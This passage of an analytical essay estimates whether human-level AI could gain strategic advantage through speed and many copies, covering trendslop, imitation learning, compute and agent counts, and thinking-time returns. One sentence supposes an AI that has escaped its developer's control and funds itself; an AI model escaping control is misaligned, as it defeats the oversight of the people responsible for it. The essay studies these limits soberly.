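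These gaps affect people too. A business student who reads only famous cases will also overestimate how often strategies succeed, and a professional's advantage comes from experience gained after the reading. The substitution argument requires the model to match that professional. A model running inside a company or a ministry could make up part of the difference from internal files, which include abandoned plans and arguments people had before they knew the result, but it would still lack most of what people settled in conversation.

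### Can prediction from the past produce a new strategy?

Felin and Holweg make an objection that would still apply if the written record were complete. They argue that language models are backward-looking because they predict from patterns in past data, while a person can form a theory that goes beyond the data and then test it by acting on it.

Felin and Holweg's main example is a language model trained in 1633 on everything people had written by then. Asked whether Galileo was right that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would answer no. Centuries of texts followed Aristotle and Ptolemy in putting the Earth at the center, and Earth-centered methods predicted the planets' movements remarkably well. Copernicus's book would be a tiny part of the training data. The astronomer Tycho Brahe had also published popular claims about astrology. Felin and Holweg think the model would have been more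 likely to endorse those claims than Galileo's astronomy, because it can judge truth only by how often and in what contexts people assert something.

Felin and Holweg think that people, unlike models, can hold a belief that the available evidence doesn't yet support, which they call a data-belief asymmetry. Most evidence may have counted against heavier-than-air flight, but the Wright brothers identified the problems they had to solve (lift, propulsion and steering) and ran experiments on each. They used their belief that flight was possible to decide which data to collect. On this view, a good business strategy is a similar bet that competitors consider wrong until it works.

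Part of Felin and Holweg's evidence is out of date. They cite findings that models fail on famous reasoning puzzles when the wording changes slightly. They also cite the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of puzzles that François Chollet designed to be unlike any in the training data. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) that Anthropic's model of that name had scored 97.5% on the original version. This result undercuts the claim that models can only repeat reasoning they have memorized. It doesn't show that next-word prediction alone would have been enough, because current models also receive a good deal of other training. Felin and Holweg allow that future systems might replicate the abilities they reserve for people.

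Another weakness of the thought experiment is that it treats a model's output as a vote among all the texts it has seen, when the output also depends on the prompt. A model given Galileo's telescope observations along with the question might weigh them, much as a reader would. Whether it would have given them enough weight against so many books is an open question that a thought experiment can't settle.

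The objection has less force against the substitution argument, which requires only a competent professional, not a Galileo. Most competent astronomers in 1633 also believed that the Sun went round the Earth, so an AI that repeated their consensus would easily have met the first premise. The objection matters more in a contest, where a strategy that everyone expects is worth less and a professional sometimes has to do something unusual. It matters most to anyone who hopes that fast, numerous copies will discover strategies that people haven't thought of.

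In 2026, *Strategy Science* returned to this question with a collection titled *Can AI Do Strategy?* The introduction lists causal reasoning among AI's significant limitations, citing Felin and Holweg among others, but also notes that current models can already generate and assess strategic proposals and are improving fast. In the same issue, McBride's *Mean Articulation Machines* (2026) attributes the difficulty to the models' sensitivity to how often patterns occur in their training data. McBride places strategic tasks on a scale from those that models perform reliably to those, such as novel science, where he considers human thinking indispensable.

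### The trendslop study

If models give the typical answer instead of the right one for the case at hand, they should give similar advice to different companies. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, tested this on seven tensions that businesses face, such as whether to make a distinctive product or sell a commodity, whether to use technology to assist workers or replace them, and whether to favor the long term or the short term.

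Romasanta and colleagues ran seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, through 15,000 simulations, each requiring a choice between two options (Rogelberg, 2026, *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*). They expected the choices to vary if the models were responding to the details of each situation. Instead, the models clustered around the same answers, mostly recommending distinctive products, assisting workers and focusing on the long term. The researchers named this tendency "trendslop".

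Romasanta and colleagues report that better prompting and more detailed information about the company had only a limited effect. Rogelberg writes that a strong preference for the same side remained in many cases even when the question was reworded or asked for an analysis of pros and cons, and that ChatGPT sometimes recommended both options instead of choosing. Romasanta and colleagues consider this a poor solution because a strategy that tries to do both can lack focus.

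They suggest that the models learned the pattern from their training text, where "augmentation" sounds progressive and "commoditization" sounds outdated. This fits how next-word training works, but the experiment varied the questions and not the training data, so it doesn't establish the cause. Later training, in which people rate a model's answers, could also favor advice that sounds modern and humane.

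The study measured what the models chose, not how their advice worked out for companies, so it can't show that the fashionable choice was wrong. If distinctive products are the better choice for most of the companies described, a model that always recommends them would often be right. The uniformity is worrying because some companies do very well by selling an ordinary product cheaply, so advice that hardly changes with the company will be wrong for at least some of them. The 15,000 runs make it very likely that the models have these preferences, but repeating a question doesn't show which answer is correct.

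A forced choice between two options also leaves out much of what strategic advice involves. A consultant would ask questions first and might change the options. It would help to know how experienced managers choose between the same pairs of options, since they read the same business press and might make similar choices. The researchers criticize a model by comparing it to a newly graduated MBA or a junior consultant who repeats what is popular. That comparison still places the model's advice within the professional range, somewhere near the bottom.

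This result is compatible with the models' success at ranking Kickstarter projects. Predicting what a crowd will pay for depends on knowing what is popular, while advising one company requires noticing how it differs from others. A rival who knows that the other side relies on a model could also exploit the habit by guessing what the model will recommend.

### How an imitator can surpass its teachers

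There are several ways a language model can end up better than any of the people it imitates, because it copies a great many of them. The usual inference, that an imitator can at best equal the people it imitates, would hold for a model that copied one person.

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small models on chess game records from the website Lichess. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500, with higher ratings meaning stronger players. The models learned to predict the next character in a game's written record, without being shown a board or told the rules.

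When the researchers had the models consistently play the move they predicted was most likely, the first two reached a rating of around 1500, well above anyone in their training data. The third, trained on games by players rated up to 1500, did not play better than those players.

A model can copy a group of players in two ways. It can choose each move as often as the players do, in which case it makes their mistakes as often as they do and can't beat the best of them. Or it can always choose the most common move, which works like a majority vote and discards mistakes that only a few players make. A setting called temperature moves the model between the two. At temperature T, the model plays a move with a probability proportional to p^(1/T), where p is the probability it learned for that move. At a temperature of 1 it plays each move with probability p, and as the temperature approaches 0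 it plays only the most likely move.

Suppose that 40% of players find the best move in a position, and the other 60% split evenly among six other moves. A model that always copies the most common move will play the best one every time, even though most players missed it. If instead 40% find the best move but 45% make the same mistake, and the remaining 15% split evenly among the other five moves, the model will always play the mistake. The table shows how often the model plays the best move at different temperatures.

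| How the players err | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.25 | T near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered over six moves | 40% | 73% | 98% | 100% |
| 45% share one mistake | 40% | 44% | 38% | 0% |

The players are equally good in both rows, which differ only in whether the players tend to make the same mistake. In the first row, the model does better than the players at every temperature below 1. In the second, it does slightly better at T = 0.5, where the rarer mistakes drop out, but worse at lower temperatures, where it makes the shared mistake more often.

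Zhang and colleagues suggest a reason the third model failed to improve. A player rated 1000 is roughly a 1500 player who blunders at random, and a vote removes the blunders. But a 1500 player also lacks ideas that a 2000 player has. In common positions, the stronger groups' moves were indeed less varied. The gain came mainly from a small share of positions where a blunder would have badly hurt the player's chances. Playing the most likely move raised the chance of winning by about two percentage points per decision on average, but by more than five in some positions. The researchers warn that their result shows a model can remove errors, but is no evidence that it can find solutions a human expert couldn't.

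Strategy probably fits the second row of the table more often than chess does. Amateur chess players mostly make different mistakes from one another, but managers and officials read the same books, hire the same consultants and copy one another, so they tend to make the same mistakes. The preferences in the trendslop study look like shared opinions of this kind, though nobody knows how many of them are mistakes. A model that copies the most common opinion in its training text can't correct a mistake that most of the writers made. Whether consulting many copies of a model would help is a separate question.

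A model might still do better if it gives more weight to experts. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extend the chess work to this case in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They observe that non-experts often share misconceptions, so a majority vote isn't reliable. But lawyers write about law more often than chemists do, so a model that learns from both will learn its law mostly from the lawyers.

The condition for this to work is easy to state for two writers, a and b. Let r be how good each writer's answer to a question is, and g the share of the text on that question that each one wrote. The model can beat both writers only if, averaged over the questions,

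E[(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)] > 0,

which means that whoever answers better also tends to write more. Imagine a general who is right about war 80% of the time and about advertising 30% of the time, and an advertising executive with the opposite record. Either one alone averages 55%. If each writes nine-tenths of the text on their own subject, a model that reproduces their answers in proportion is right 75% of the time on both. If they write equally about everything, the model is right 55% of the time and gains nothing. If each writes mostly about the other's subject, it falls to 35%.

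Abreu and colleagues tested these ideas by inventing a world of fictional facts and simulating experts who wrote about it, some of them wrongly. When the experts' errors were independent, a model that learned from 100 experts, each right about only a fifth of the facts, answered more than 80% of questions correctly. When each expert knew 1% or 10% of the facts but mostly wrote about those, a model that learned from enough experts came close to a perfect score. The model did better the more strictly the experts kept to what they knew.

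Human writing may be a poor source for learning strategy. People who run wars and companies publish little while they are doing it, and much of the public text comes from commentators, consultants and enthusiasts. Even a model that gives extra weight to expert writing can't learn from practitioners who wrote nothing. Human writing is a better source for the subjects that a strategist draws on, such as law, finance, logistics and the politics of a given country, where specialists write most of the serious text. The strongest form of the argument from breadth is that no human strategist is competent in all of those subjects, and a model that is could notice an opportunity that requires several of them at once.

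Abreu and colleagues also tested whether a model can combine what different experts know. Each question required two facts known to different experts, so no single expert could answer it. The model got 34% right, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts, and more than 60% when it wrote out the intermediate step. So a model that imitates experts can reach some conclusions that none of them held, at least with simple facts in an artificial world. Inventing a strategy takes much more than combining facts, and the researchers say their framework doesn't cover the discovery of new skills.

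A model trained to imitate people can also surpass them by searching. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned first from human games and then by playing against itself, and it examined many possible continuations before each move. Search works well in Go because the rules are exact and the winner is clear. Governments don't compete under such rules, so a model searching through possible plans has to rely on its own predictions of how each opponent would respond, which it learned to make from the same incomplete record.

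Developers already train models by rewarding results as well as by imitation. In *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (2025), for example, researchers had agents play against each other and trained on the moves that tended to win. Such training could supply some of what human writers left out, because a model learns from its own failures, including ones nobody would have published. But it requires a way to tell which moves worked. Csaszar (2026), in *Can AI Do Strategy?*, argues that AI can do strategy if people make strategy verifiable, and doesn't expect AI strategy to come from a chief executive asking a chatbot for the company's next move. A model can find out within minutes whether it has broken into a test network, and can try again thousands of times, but a rivalry between two states happens once and may take decades to resolve. Most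 of what a model can learn about such a rivalry therefore still comes from what people chose to write down.

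## How fast could human-level AI think, and how many copies could run?

The substitution argument depends on running an AI with ordinary judgment fast and in many copies, and hardware limits both. Researchers measure a chip's work in operations, which are single multiplications or additions. Estimating the number of copies requires knowing how many operations the available chips can perform each second and how many one copy uses in that time.

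### Dividing the training run by the cost of a copy

Karnofsky gets his figure of hundreds of millions of copies by dividing the operations used to train a model by the operations one copy uses in a year. The result is the number of copies that the same amount of computing could keep running for a year after training ends.

Karnofsky assumes 10³⁰ operations for training and 10¹⁴ operations per second for each copy in the footnotes to his Cold Takes essay. Dividing the first number by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds of running time. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so this is roughly 300 million years, or 300 million copies running for one year. Karnofsky compares this with the US armed forces, which have less than a hundredth as many people.

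He adapted both inputs from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which forecasts the computing needed for human-like AI partly by comparison with the brain. He assumes such AI arrives around 2036. His figure for the computing needed to run it is a tenth of the report's central estimate, and his figure for training it is ten times the report's central estimate of what developers will have available by then. He notes that the report's central assumptions, which put the AI's arrival later, would give even more copies.

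Today's training runs are far smaller. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI development, estimated to have used more than 10²⁶ operations in training. By September of that year, Epoch's largest published estimate for any model was about 5 × 10²⁶. If one copy needs 10¹⁵ operations per second, a common rough figure for the human brain, that much computation could run one copy for 5 × 10¹¹ seconds, or about 16,000 copies for a year.

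Karnofsky's answer is about 20,000 times larger, because he assumes a training run 2,000 times larger and copies that each need a tenth of the compute. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year over the past decade. If that continued, a run of 10³⁰ operations would arrive around 2031, earlier than Karnofsky assumed. But better hardware accounted for only about 1.5-fold of that yearly growth, and higher spending accounted for the rest. By my simple calculation from those rates, the 2031 run would cost about 150 times as much as the 2025 one.

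The computation needed to run each copy is harder to estimate, because nobody knows how many operations human-level strategic judgment takes. The brain figure is a guess based on brains, but Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (October 2025) offers a way to estimate the requirement from a real model. Epoch estimates that GPT-5 used 100 to 600 billion operations for each token it wrote, and that humans think at about 380 words a minute, or about eight tokens a second. A copy of GPT-5 writing at that pace would need at most about 5 × 10¹² operations per second, about 1/200 of the brain figure. The table shows how many copies each combination of inputs would support for a year.

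| Operations per second for one copy | Training run of 5 × 10²⁶ | Training run of 10³⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10¹² (GPT-5 at the pace of human thought) | 3.2 million | 6.3 billion |
| 10¹⁴ (Karnofsky) | 160,000 | 317 million |
| 10¹⁵ (the brain figure) | 16,000 | 32 million |

The top row is too generous. It treats a GPT-5 token as equal to a token of human thought, and it assumes that chips run at full capacity, whereas Epoch assumes they reach only 5% to 30% of capacity when serving a model. Models also often give better answers when they reason for longer. If the first AI with human-level strategic judgment needs long reasoning to reach that level, each copy could take a lot of compute to run, and there might be few copies at first.

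The method also leaves out working hours. A copy that runs all year works 8,760 hours, while a full-time employee works about 2,000, so 16,000 copies would work as many hours as about 70,000 employees.

### Counting from the hardware that companies have

A training run understates a developer's computing resources because it uses only some of the hardware for part of a year. Epoch estimated that in 2025 OpenAI's chips for running models, rather than training them, could do about 10²⁵ operations a day. In a year, they could do about seven times the 5 × 10²⁶ operations of the training run. At the brain figure, those chips would support about 100,000 workers.

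Epoch preferred to count tokens, and estimated that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion a day. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens, so by that measure GPT-5 did the thinking of about 80 million people. On software tasks that take a person an hour, however, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens, so the same output matches the work of only 2.4 to 24 million people. Epoch combined the two approaches to estimate 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The estimate covers only tasks that GPT-5 could do. It also assumes an eight-hour day, so one copy that runs nonstop counts as three workers.

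OpenAI had only a small part of the world's AI chips. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts the world total in January 2026 at about 15 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch's 7 million workers ran on about 480,000 H100-equivalents, so the same method would give more than 200 million workers worldwide.

Estimates of how many copies could run can be too high if they count only operations, because memory may run out first. While a copy works on a long task, the chips must hold its instructions, notes and earlier steps in fast memory, and the copy rereads all of this each time it acts. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, more than 85% of the tokens that agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps, using software tools) used on the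 platform OpenRouter came from this kind of rereading. Rereading needs few new operations, but the stored text takes up memory the whole time.

Two Epoch AI estimates show how much the number of copies depends on the workload. Epoch's *Is a compute crunch coming?* calculates how fast the open model Kimi K2.6 could run on 3.4 million of Nvidia's newest chips, about 40% of world supply at the end of 2025. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which collects Epoch's posts, gives the result as about 20 billion tokens a second. That would be enough for more than 2 billion copies thinking at a human pace of eight tokens a second. But the estimate is for short requests, with 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out. A separate Epoch index is based on agents that each hold 262,000 tokens in memory, which leaves room for far fewer copies.

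On that index, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while peak operations per second grew only 2.6-fold. The Russian article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports these figures and attributes most of the growth to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, whose memory and connections suit long tasks. In a test with a real model, Blackwell hardware delivered only about half of what the index predicted. Epoch expects growth to slow because Nvidia's next generation should improve capacity per chip about 2.2-fold, compared with 8-fold for the newest Blackwell chips.

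The most direct estimate, from a report by Jason Li summarized on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page in October 2026, is that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on leading models, or billions on efficient open ones. No single developer will have all of those chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing in 2025, according to the same page. A developer with a tenth of the chips that used them only to run agents could run 3 to 17 million, which is in line with Amodei's expectation of millions of instances in about 2027. These agents would have the abilities of current models, and the summary doesn't give their speed.

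### How fast a copy thinks

People speak at roughly 150 words a minute and read at roughly 240, or about three and five tokens a second. Leading models commonly write at roughly 50 to 150 tokens a second. Developers sell fast modes that run a few times quicker for a higher price, and makers of specialized chips have run smaller models at more than 1,000 tokens a second. By Epoch's figure for human thought, a leading model at ordinary speed would think 6 to 18 times as fast as a person, and a model at 1,000 tokens a second about 120 times as fast.

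Models read even faster than they write. They can process the words of a document in parallel, but must write one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before. Genewein and colleagues note that current models can read several books in seconds.

Forecasters use different estimates of human thinking speed when they compare AI with people. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about rapid AI progress, projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed, which it equates with 500 words a second. This implies that a person thinks at 600 words a minute. Using Epoch's estimate of 380 words a minute, the same copies would think almost 80 times as fast as a person.

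Tokens per second is a poor measure of thinking speed because the amount of thought in a token varies. By Epoch's figures, a person spends about 30,000 tokens' worth of thought in an hour, while GPT-5 needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens for software tasks that take a person an hour. At 100 tokens a second, a copy would seem to think 12 times as fast as a person, but it would take between 17 minutes and almost three hours to finish one of these tasks. On some other tasks, such as translation, GPT-5 uses far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest.

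A developer can also get answers sooner without raising the token rate by having a model follow several lines of reasoning in parallel. Genewein and colleagues count both higher token rates and parallel reasoning as ways to speed up thinking, but say each may bring diminishing returns. Parallel reasoning helps only with steps that don't depend on one another, and working out a negotiating position or a war plan often involves a long chain of dependent steps.

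Agents also spend much of their time waiting for programs to run, pages to load and people to reply. The blog post *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (01.me, 2026) estimates that agents using ordinary desktop software are no faster than people and sometimes slower, because they take 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps.

### Why speed costs copies

To write one token, a chip must move the model's weights from memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic. When only one copy is running, those circuits are idle most of the time while the weights arrive. Operators therefore run many copies in a batch, so that one pass through the weights produces a token for each copy. A bigger batch produces more tokens per second in total, but each pass takes longer, so each copy runs more slowly.

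Suppose, as a simplified example, that a group of chips needs 10 milliseconds to move the weights, plus 0.1 milliseconds for each copy in the batch.

| Copies in the batch | Tokens per second for each copy | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 99 |
| 100 | 50 | 5,000 |
| 400 | 20 | 8,000 |
| 900 | 10 | 9,000 |

Running a hundred copies instead of one on the same hardware halves each copy's speed and has almost no other downside, so nobody runs a copy alone unless speed is very valuable. Making each copy five times as fast, from 10 to 50 tokens a second, means running one-ninth as many. *Continuous doesn't mean slow* treats the trade as even, with a tenth as many AIs running ten times as fast, which is a little optimistic about speed, at least on ordinary chips. Operators can give up fewer copies for the same gain in speed by spreading a model over more chips or by using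 hardware that keeps the weights next to the arithmetic circuits. The AI 2027 projection relies mostly on specialized chips for running models. Even so, an operator cannot run the largest estimated number of copies at the highest estimated speed.

### What an hour of agent work costs

Epoch estimated that a software task that takes a person an hour would cost $1 to $10 with GPT-5, compared with $50 to $100 for a software engineer. It priced the 100,000 to 1 million tokens the task would take at $10 per million, OpenAI's rate at the time. At that rate, an hour of the agent's own running time would cost $3.60 if it wrote 100 tokens a second without pausing, or 360,000 tokens in total. Time spent waiting would lower that cost, and charges for rereading would raise it.

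At that rate, running a million agents all year would cost about $32 billion, more than twice the $13 billion a year that Epoch says OpenAI was spending on computing in mid-2025. A government or one of the largest companies could afford that. An AI that had escaped its developer's control and had to earn its own money would have to start with far fewer agents.

The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, according to Epoch. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the underlying computing cost falls at least fourfold a year, and attribute the rest of the price drop to better ways of serving models and to competition. This trend helps the substitution argument more than it helps most forecasts, because the argument requires only human-level judgment, and the price of a fixed level of ability falls each year. However, Genewein and colleagues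 warn that in adversarial settings both sides may need the most capable models and use them heavily, which would cancel some of the savings.

Figures that OpenAI published in September 2026 give some support to that warning. The investor Tunguz calculates from them that a 40-fold rise in spending on computing bought only about three times as many hours of work. More than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to step in.

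### How many agents companies run now

Anthropic has published one of the few direct counts. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The count excludes customers' agents, so it reflects how much work Anthropic gave its own agents, not how many its hardware could run. Its closeness to the 16,000 copies from the training-run calculation is a coincidence, since that number would change tenfold with a different guess about how much compute each copy needs.

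Thirty thousand agents are still far fewer than the millions Amodei projects. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing, which combines more chips, better chips and more efficient software, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate Anthropic could reach a million agents in about a year and a half, if it used the growth to run more copies of similar models rather than to train or run larger ones.

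Anthropic's figures also give a rough idea of how fast agents work in practice. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic's monitoring system analyzed more than 1 billion agent decisions in August. If those came from the same 30,000 agents, each made a decision about once every 80 seconds. This doesn't directly measure thinking speed, because one decision can involve a lot of reading and writing. The 80 seconds also include time spent waiting for tests to finish, for people to answer, and for an automated monitor to check each action, which usually takes seconds. A faster model would shorten only the time it spends thinking.

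## Can more thinking time make up for ordinary judgment?

An AI that thinks faster than its opponent can use the speed in two ways. It can think more about each decision, doing weeks of work on an offer in the day its opponent takes to consider it. Or it can do as much thinking per decision as a person would and act several times before its opponent acts once. Thinking more helps only if it improves the decision, and acting more often is possible only if thinking takes up most of the time between decisions.

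### What longer thinking buys in board games

Chess engines give the cleanest measurements, because a program can play against itself with one side getting more time. Chess players express strength in Elo ratings. A player rated d points above an opponent can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%.

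In 2016 Andreas Strangmüller, who tests chess engines, matched the engine Komodo 9.3 against itself, giving one side twice as much time as the other. Going from 10 to 20 seconds a game added 144 Elo points, which means the side with more time scored about 70%. Each further doubling added less, and going from 21 to 43 minutes added 51 points, or a score of about 57%. By then the engine was making so few mistakes that most games ended in draws.

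Extra thinking time also brings diminishing returns because each further move an engine looks ahead takes more computation than the last. If seeing one move further means examining twice as many positions, doubling the engine's time adds one move of foresight, and multiplying it by a thousand adds only about ten.

In Go, thinking time was enough to raise a program from about professional strength to far above it. When DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) played the moves its neural network suggested without searching ahead, its rating was about 3,055, close to that of an earlier version that had beaten a professional. When it spent a few seconds per move using the same network to examine possible continuations, its rating was about 5,185, well above that of the version that beat Lee Sedol. This may be the best precedent for the substitution argument, since the network's instant judgment was roughly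 that of a professional and the rest of the program's strength came from search.

In 2021, Andy Jones measured how well search during play can substitute for training in programs that play the board game Hex. Each tenfold increase in training computation let a program reach the same strength with about one-fifteenth as much search. Within the range he tested, a poorly trained program with enough time could therefore match a well-trained one that moved quickly.

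A strategist who plans several moves ahead has to guess how the other side will reply. If each guess is right 80% of the time, a plan that relies on ten of them in a row will go as expected only about 11% of the time. Thinking longer lets the strategist work out more branches of the plan, but it doesn't make each guess much more accurate.

### What it buys for language models

Language models also do better with more thinking time, but the gains flatten in a similar way. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the original version of François Chollet's abstract reasoning puzzles, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing, a gain of about 1.6 percentage points per doubling. Most of the extra computing went to more attempts at each puzzle, which a fast model could make one after another.

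In early 2025 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues extended a single line of reasoning in their model, s1, by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. Its score on 30 problems from an American high school mathematics competition rose from 50% to 57%, a gain of two problems. The gains leveled off after about six extensions, and further extensions tended to send the model into repetitive loops.

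What a model already knows limits how much extra time can help. Charlie Snell and colleagues found in 2024 that on easy and moderately difficult mathematics problems, spending more computing on each answer could work better than using a model about 14 times larger. On the hardest problems, the extra computing helped very little, and more training was more effective.

Longer thinking can make judgment worse. In 2025 Aryo Gema and colleagues collected tasks on which models became less accurate as they reasoned for longer. In one, the models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. With little reasoning they relied on hours of study, but with more reasoning some gave more weight to sleep and stress, which were worse predictors in that data. Showing the models a few worked examples largely corrected the mistake. Strategic questions are more like this task than like a mathematics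 problem, because a strategist can think of many plausible considerations but only a few of them matter.

Extra time probably helps strategic judgment most when the AI spends it gathering facts. The research advantage that the forecaster at Telling the Future described came from reading, which gives a model new information. Going over the same facts again helps less. For example, the simulated market in *CEO-Bench* pauses while a model thinks, so the model can deliberate longer without losing time in the market, but GPT-5.6 Sol still went bankrupt in two of its three runs.

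### Vinge's dog

An old objection holds that speed cannot make up for a mind's basic limits. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of "doggy living". He called a human-like mind that merely runs faster "weak superhumanity". He thought "strong superhumanity", a mind that is better as well as faster, would be profoundly different, and that most speculation about superintelligence wrongly assumed the weak kind.

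The objection has less force against an AI that already has human-level judgment, as another example in Vinge's own essay shows. Just before his dog example, he asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Vinge has little doubt that the prisoner, within a few years of his own time, would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set him free. The prisoner is an ordinary person with a great deal of time, which is close to what the substitution argument assumes.

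A person can write down a conclusion, check it the next day and build on it, but a dog can't. In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman compare this difference to a threshold in computing. Some very simple machines can carry out any computation if they have enough parts, and once a machine passes that threshold, its total resources matter more than how sophisticated each part is. Barak and Edelman suggest that humans crossed a similar threshold with language. They argue that Newton was no cleverer than Archimedes but had more earlier work to build on.

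Newton built on the work of many people who had observed the world for centuries, but an AI thinking in a data center gets no new observations while it thinks. Vinge himself expected a speeded-up mind to "burn out" within a few weeks of outside time. The loops that s1 fell into suggest that a model with nothing new to consider can run out of useful thoughts much sooner.

Vinge's doubt still applies to specific things a model doesn't know. If a model never learned how experienced negotiators sense that the other side is about to give way, thinking about the negotiation fifty times longer won't teach it. Vinge adds that a dog's mind might do better if someone cleverly rewired it before speeding it up. An AI could likewise use its time to research better AI, but that wouldn't support the strict substitution argument.

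### Deciding more often

A decision cycle is the time from one decision to the next, including the wait for results. If p is the share of the cycle spent thinking, and thinking becomes s times faster, the whole cycle runs faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Computer engineers use Amdahl's law to work out how much faster a program runs when they speed up only part of it.

If a ten-day cycle has one day of thinking and nine days of waiting, making the thinking 50 times faster cuts it to about half an hour, but the cycle still lasts just over nine days, about 10% less than before. If nine of the ten days are thinking, the same speedup cuts the cycle to about 28 hours, which is 8.5 times faster. The table gives the overall speedup for several shares of thinking time, and its last column gives the maximum possible speedup, however fast the thinking.

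| Share of the cycle spent thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 50 times faster | Thinking takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 50% | 1.82 | 1.96 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 34 | 100 |

In the top two rows, an AI that thinks ten times faster than a person already has almost all the benefit it can get from speed. Going from 10 to 50 times human speed matters only when thinking takes up nearly the whole cycle.

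Many of the most important strategic decisions mostly involve waiting for results. America's central bank, the Federal Reserve, holds eight scheduled meetings a year to set interest rates, and a change in rates can take a year or more to have its full effect on prices. A committee that thought 50 times faster could meet every day, but it would be changing rates long before it could see the effects of the last change. A company opening a factory, a drug maker running a clinical trial and a government building warships face the same problem.

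Breaking into a computer network is at the other extreme, because each command gets a reply in a fraction of a second and the intruder spends nearly all the time working out what to try next. Searching a program's code for weaknesses and drafting a legal filing against a deadline are similar.

Both deliberation and communication caused delays in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. President Kennedy learned on October 16 that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and announced a naval blockade on October 22. He and his advisers spent most of the days in between arguing about what to do, while Soviet crews kept working on the sites. Advisers who thought 50 times faster could have settled on a plan the same day. But on October 26, Nikita Khrushchev's letter proposing a way out took most of the day to reach Washington from the American embassy in Moscow, and faster thinking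 at either end would have made little difference. The two governments set up a direct line the following year.

Once thinking takes almost no time, competitors start paying to shorten other delays. Stock traders reached this point years ago, when programs began making decisions faster than people could. Traders with equally fast programs competed over whose messages arrived first. In 2010, Spread Networks finished a fiber-optic cable between Chicago and New Jersey, at a reported cost of about $300 million, to save traders about three thousandths of a second on each round trip.

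In a negotiation, an AI has to wait while the other side thinks, and it can't speed that up. In the meantime it can take actions elsewhere that don't depend on the answer, or prepare a response to each possible answer. An AI with a slow opponent may therefore get several moves for each of the opponent's, but only in contests where it has something useful to do before hearing back.

When most of a cycle is spent waiting for results, an AI can still use its speed to think longer. In the ten-day cycle with one day of thinking, an AI running 50 times faster than a person could do 50 days' worth of thinking in that day, or 500 days' worth if it also thought while it waited. But at that length, each extra day of thinking helps less and less, and the more slowly results arrive, the more the AI has to rely on predicting them.

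### Does skill matter less over longer horizons?

Barak and Edelman claim that better information processing helps less the further ahead one tries to predict, because events depend on many people who are hard to predict. They accept that AI will surpass people in many fields, including software engineering, hacking and marketing. They expect an AI engineer to be far better than a human engineer, but an AI chief executive to have little or no advantage over a human one. They don't deny that an AI could make long-term plans.

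Barak and Edelman's main analogy is weather forecasting. Complex computer models easily beat simple rules over the next few days, but their advantage shrinks with longer forecasts until the simple rules do about as well. They think the same is true of economic forecasting. They also cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who advises forecasters to concentrate on questions of medium difficulty, where effort helps most. On easy questions a rule of thumb does nearly as well, and on some hard ones even sophisticated statistics do no better than chance.

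The mathematics behind the weather example is simple. In a chaotic system, small errors in measuring the present grow exponentially. If an error of size e doubles every k days, and a forecast becomes useless once the error reaches size E, the forecast is useful for

k × log₂(E/e) days.

If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measuring today's weather ten times more accurately extends the useful forecast by less than a week. This is true however accurate the measurements already are, so each additional week takes more effort than the last.

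But the same example shows that skill lets people forecast further ahead. Useful weather forecasts have lengthened by about a day per decade as satellites, computers and models improved. Skill also helps in forecasting human affairs, where the superforecasters studied by Barbara Mellers and colleagues could see several times further ahead than regular forecasters. Diminishing returns can still be worth having, especially in a contest where a slight advantage is enough to win.

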